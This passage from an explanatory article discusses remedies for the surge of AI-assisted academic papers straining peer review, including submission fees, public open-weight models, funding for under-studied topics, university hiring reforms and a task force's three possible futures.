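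Journals could charge submission fees that rise with the number of papers an author has under review. Gartenberg and colleagues raise this option without endorsing it. Such fees would put a price on reviewers' time, but authors with little money would need exemptions.

Shared public models are closer to practice than they may seem. *When AI Meets Science*, a study by researchers at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, ran an open-weight model there 880 million times to classify abstracts, which took about 92 hours on 96 graphics processors. The researchers didn't need a company's permission, and others can use the same version, but a company, Alibaba, developed the model. A public system that also controlled the training data would cost far more, and funders would have to pay for it again whenever it fell too far behind newer models.

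Companies could keep retired models available to researchers and announce every change. If being opaque is profitable, they have little reason to do so for free. Universities that negotiate together, funders that attach conditions to grants, and states that regulate or buy AI services have more leverage than any single research team.

Topic convergence needs a different remedy. If researchers converge on topics with plentiful data, funders can pay for data collection on other topics, including an ethnographer's year in a town with no online forum. Crockett also asks for continued investment in qualitative work, because some parts of social life are hard to quantify.

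Universities have the most direct influence on the volume of papers. Gartenberg and colleagues want them to disclose publication bonuses, stop counting articles and read the work of the people they hire. The reading can be manageable. If a department asked 20 shortlisted candidates for two papers each, and two of its five committee members read each paper, each member would read 16 papers. Personal judgement can favour well-connected candidates, though, and counting articles partly protects against that. A school that stops counting on its own may also fall in the rankings, so associations would need to persuade many schools to change together, or persuade the compilers of the rankings to change.

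The task force describes three possible futures for peer review. In one, the surge passes as journals get better at filtering out weak AI-written papers. In another, exhausted reviewers withdraw and AI agents review AI-written manuscripts. In the third, journals and universities reward better questions and methods, which the task force considers the hardest path and the most worthwhile. If some universities changed their promotion rules and others didn't, *Organization Science* could repeat its comparison of schools to see whether volume falls at those that stop rewarding it.
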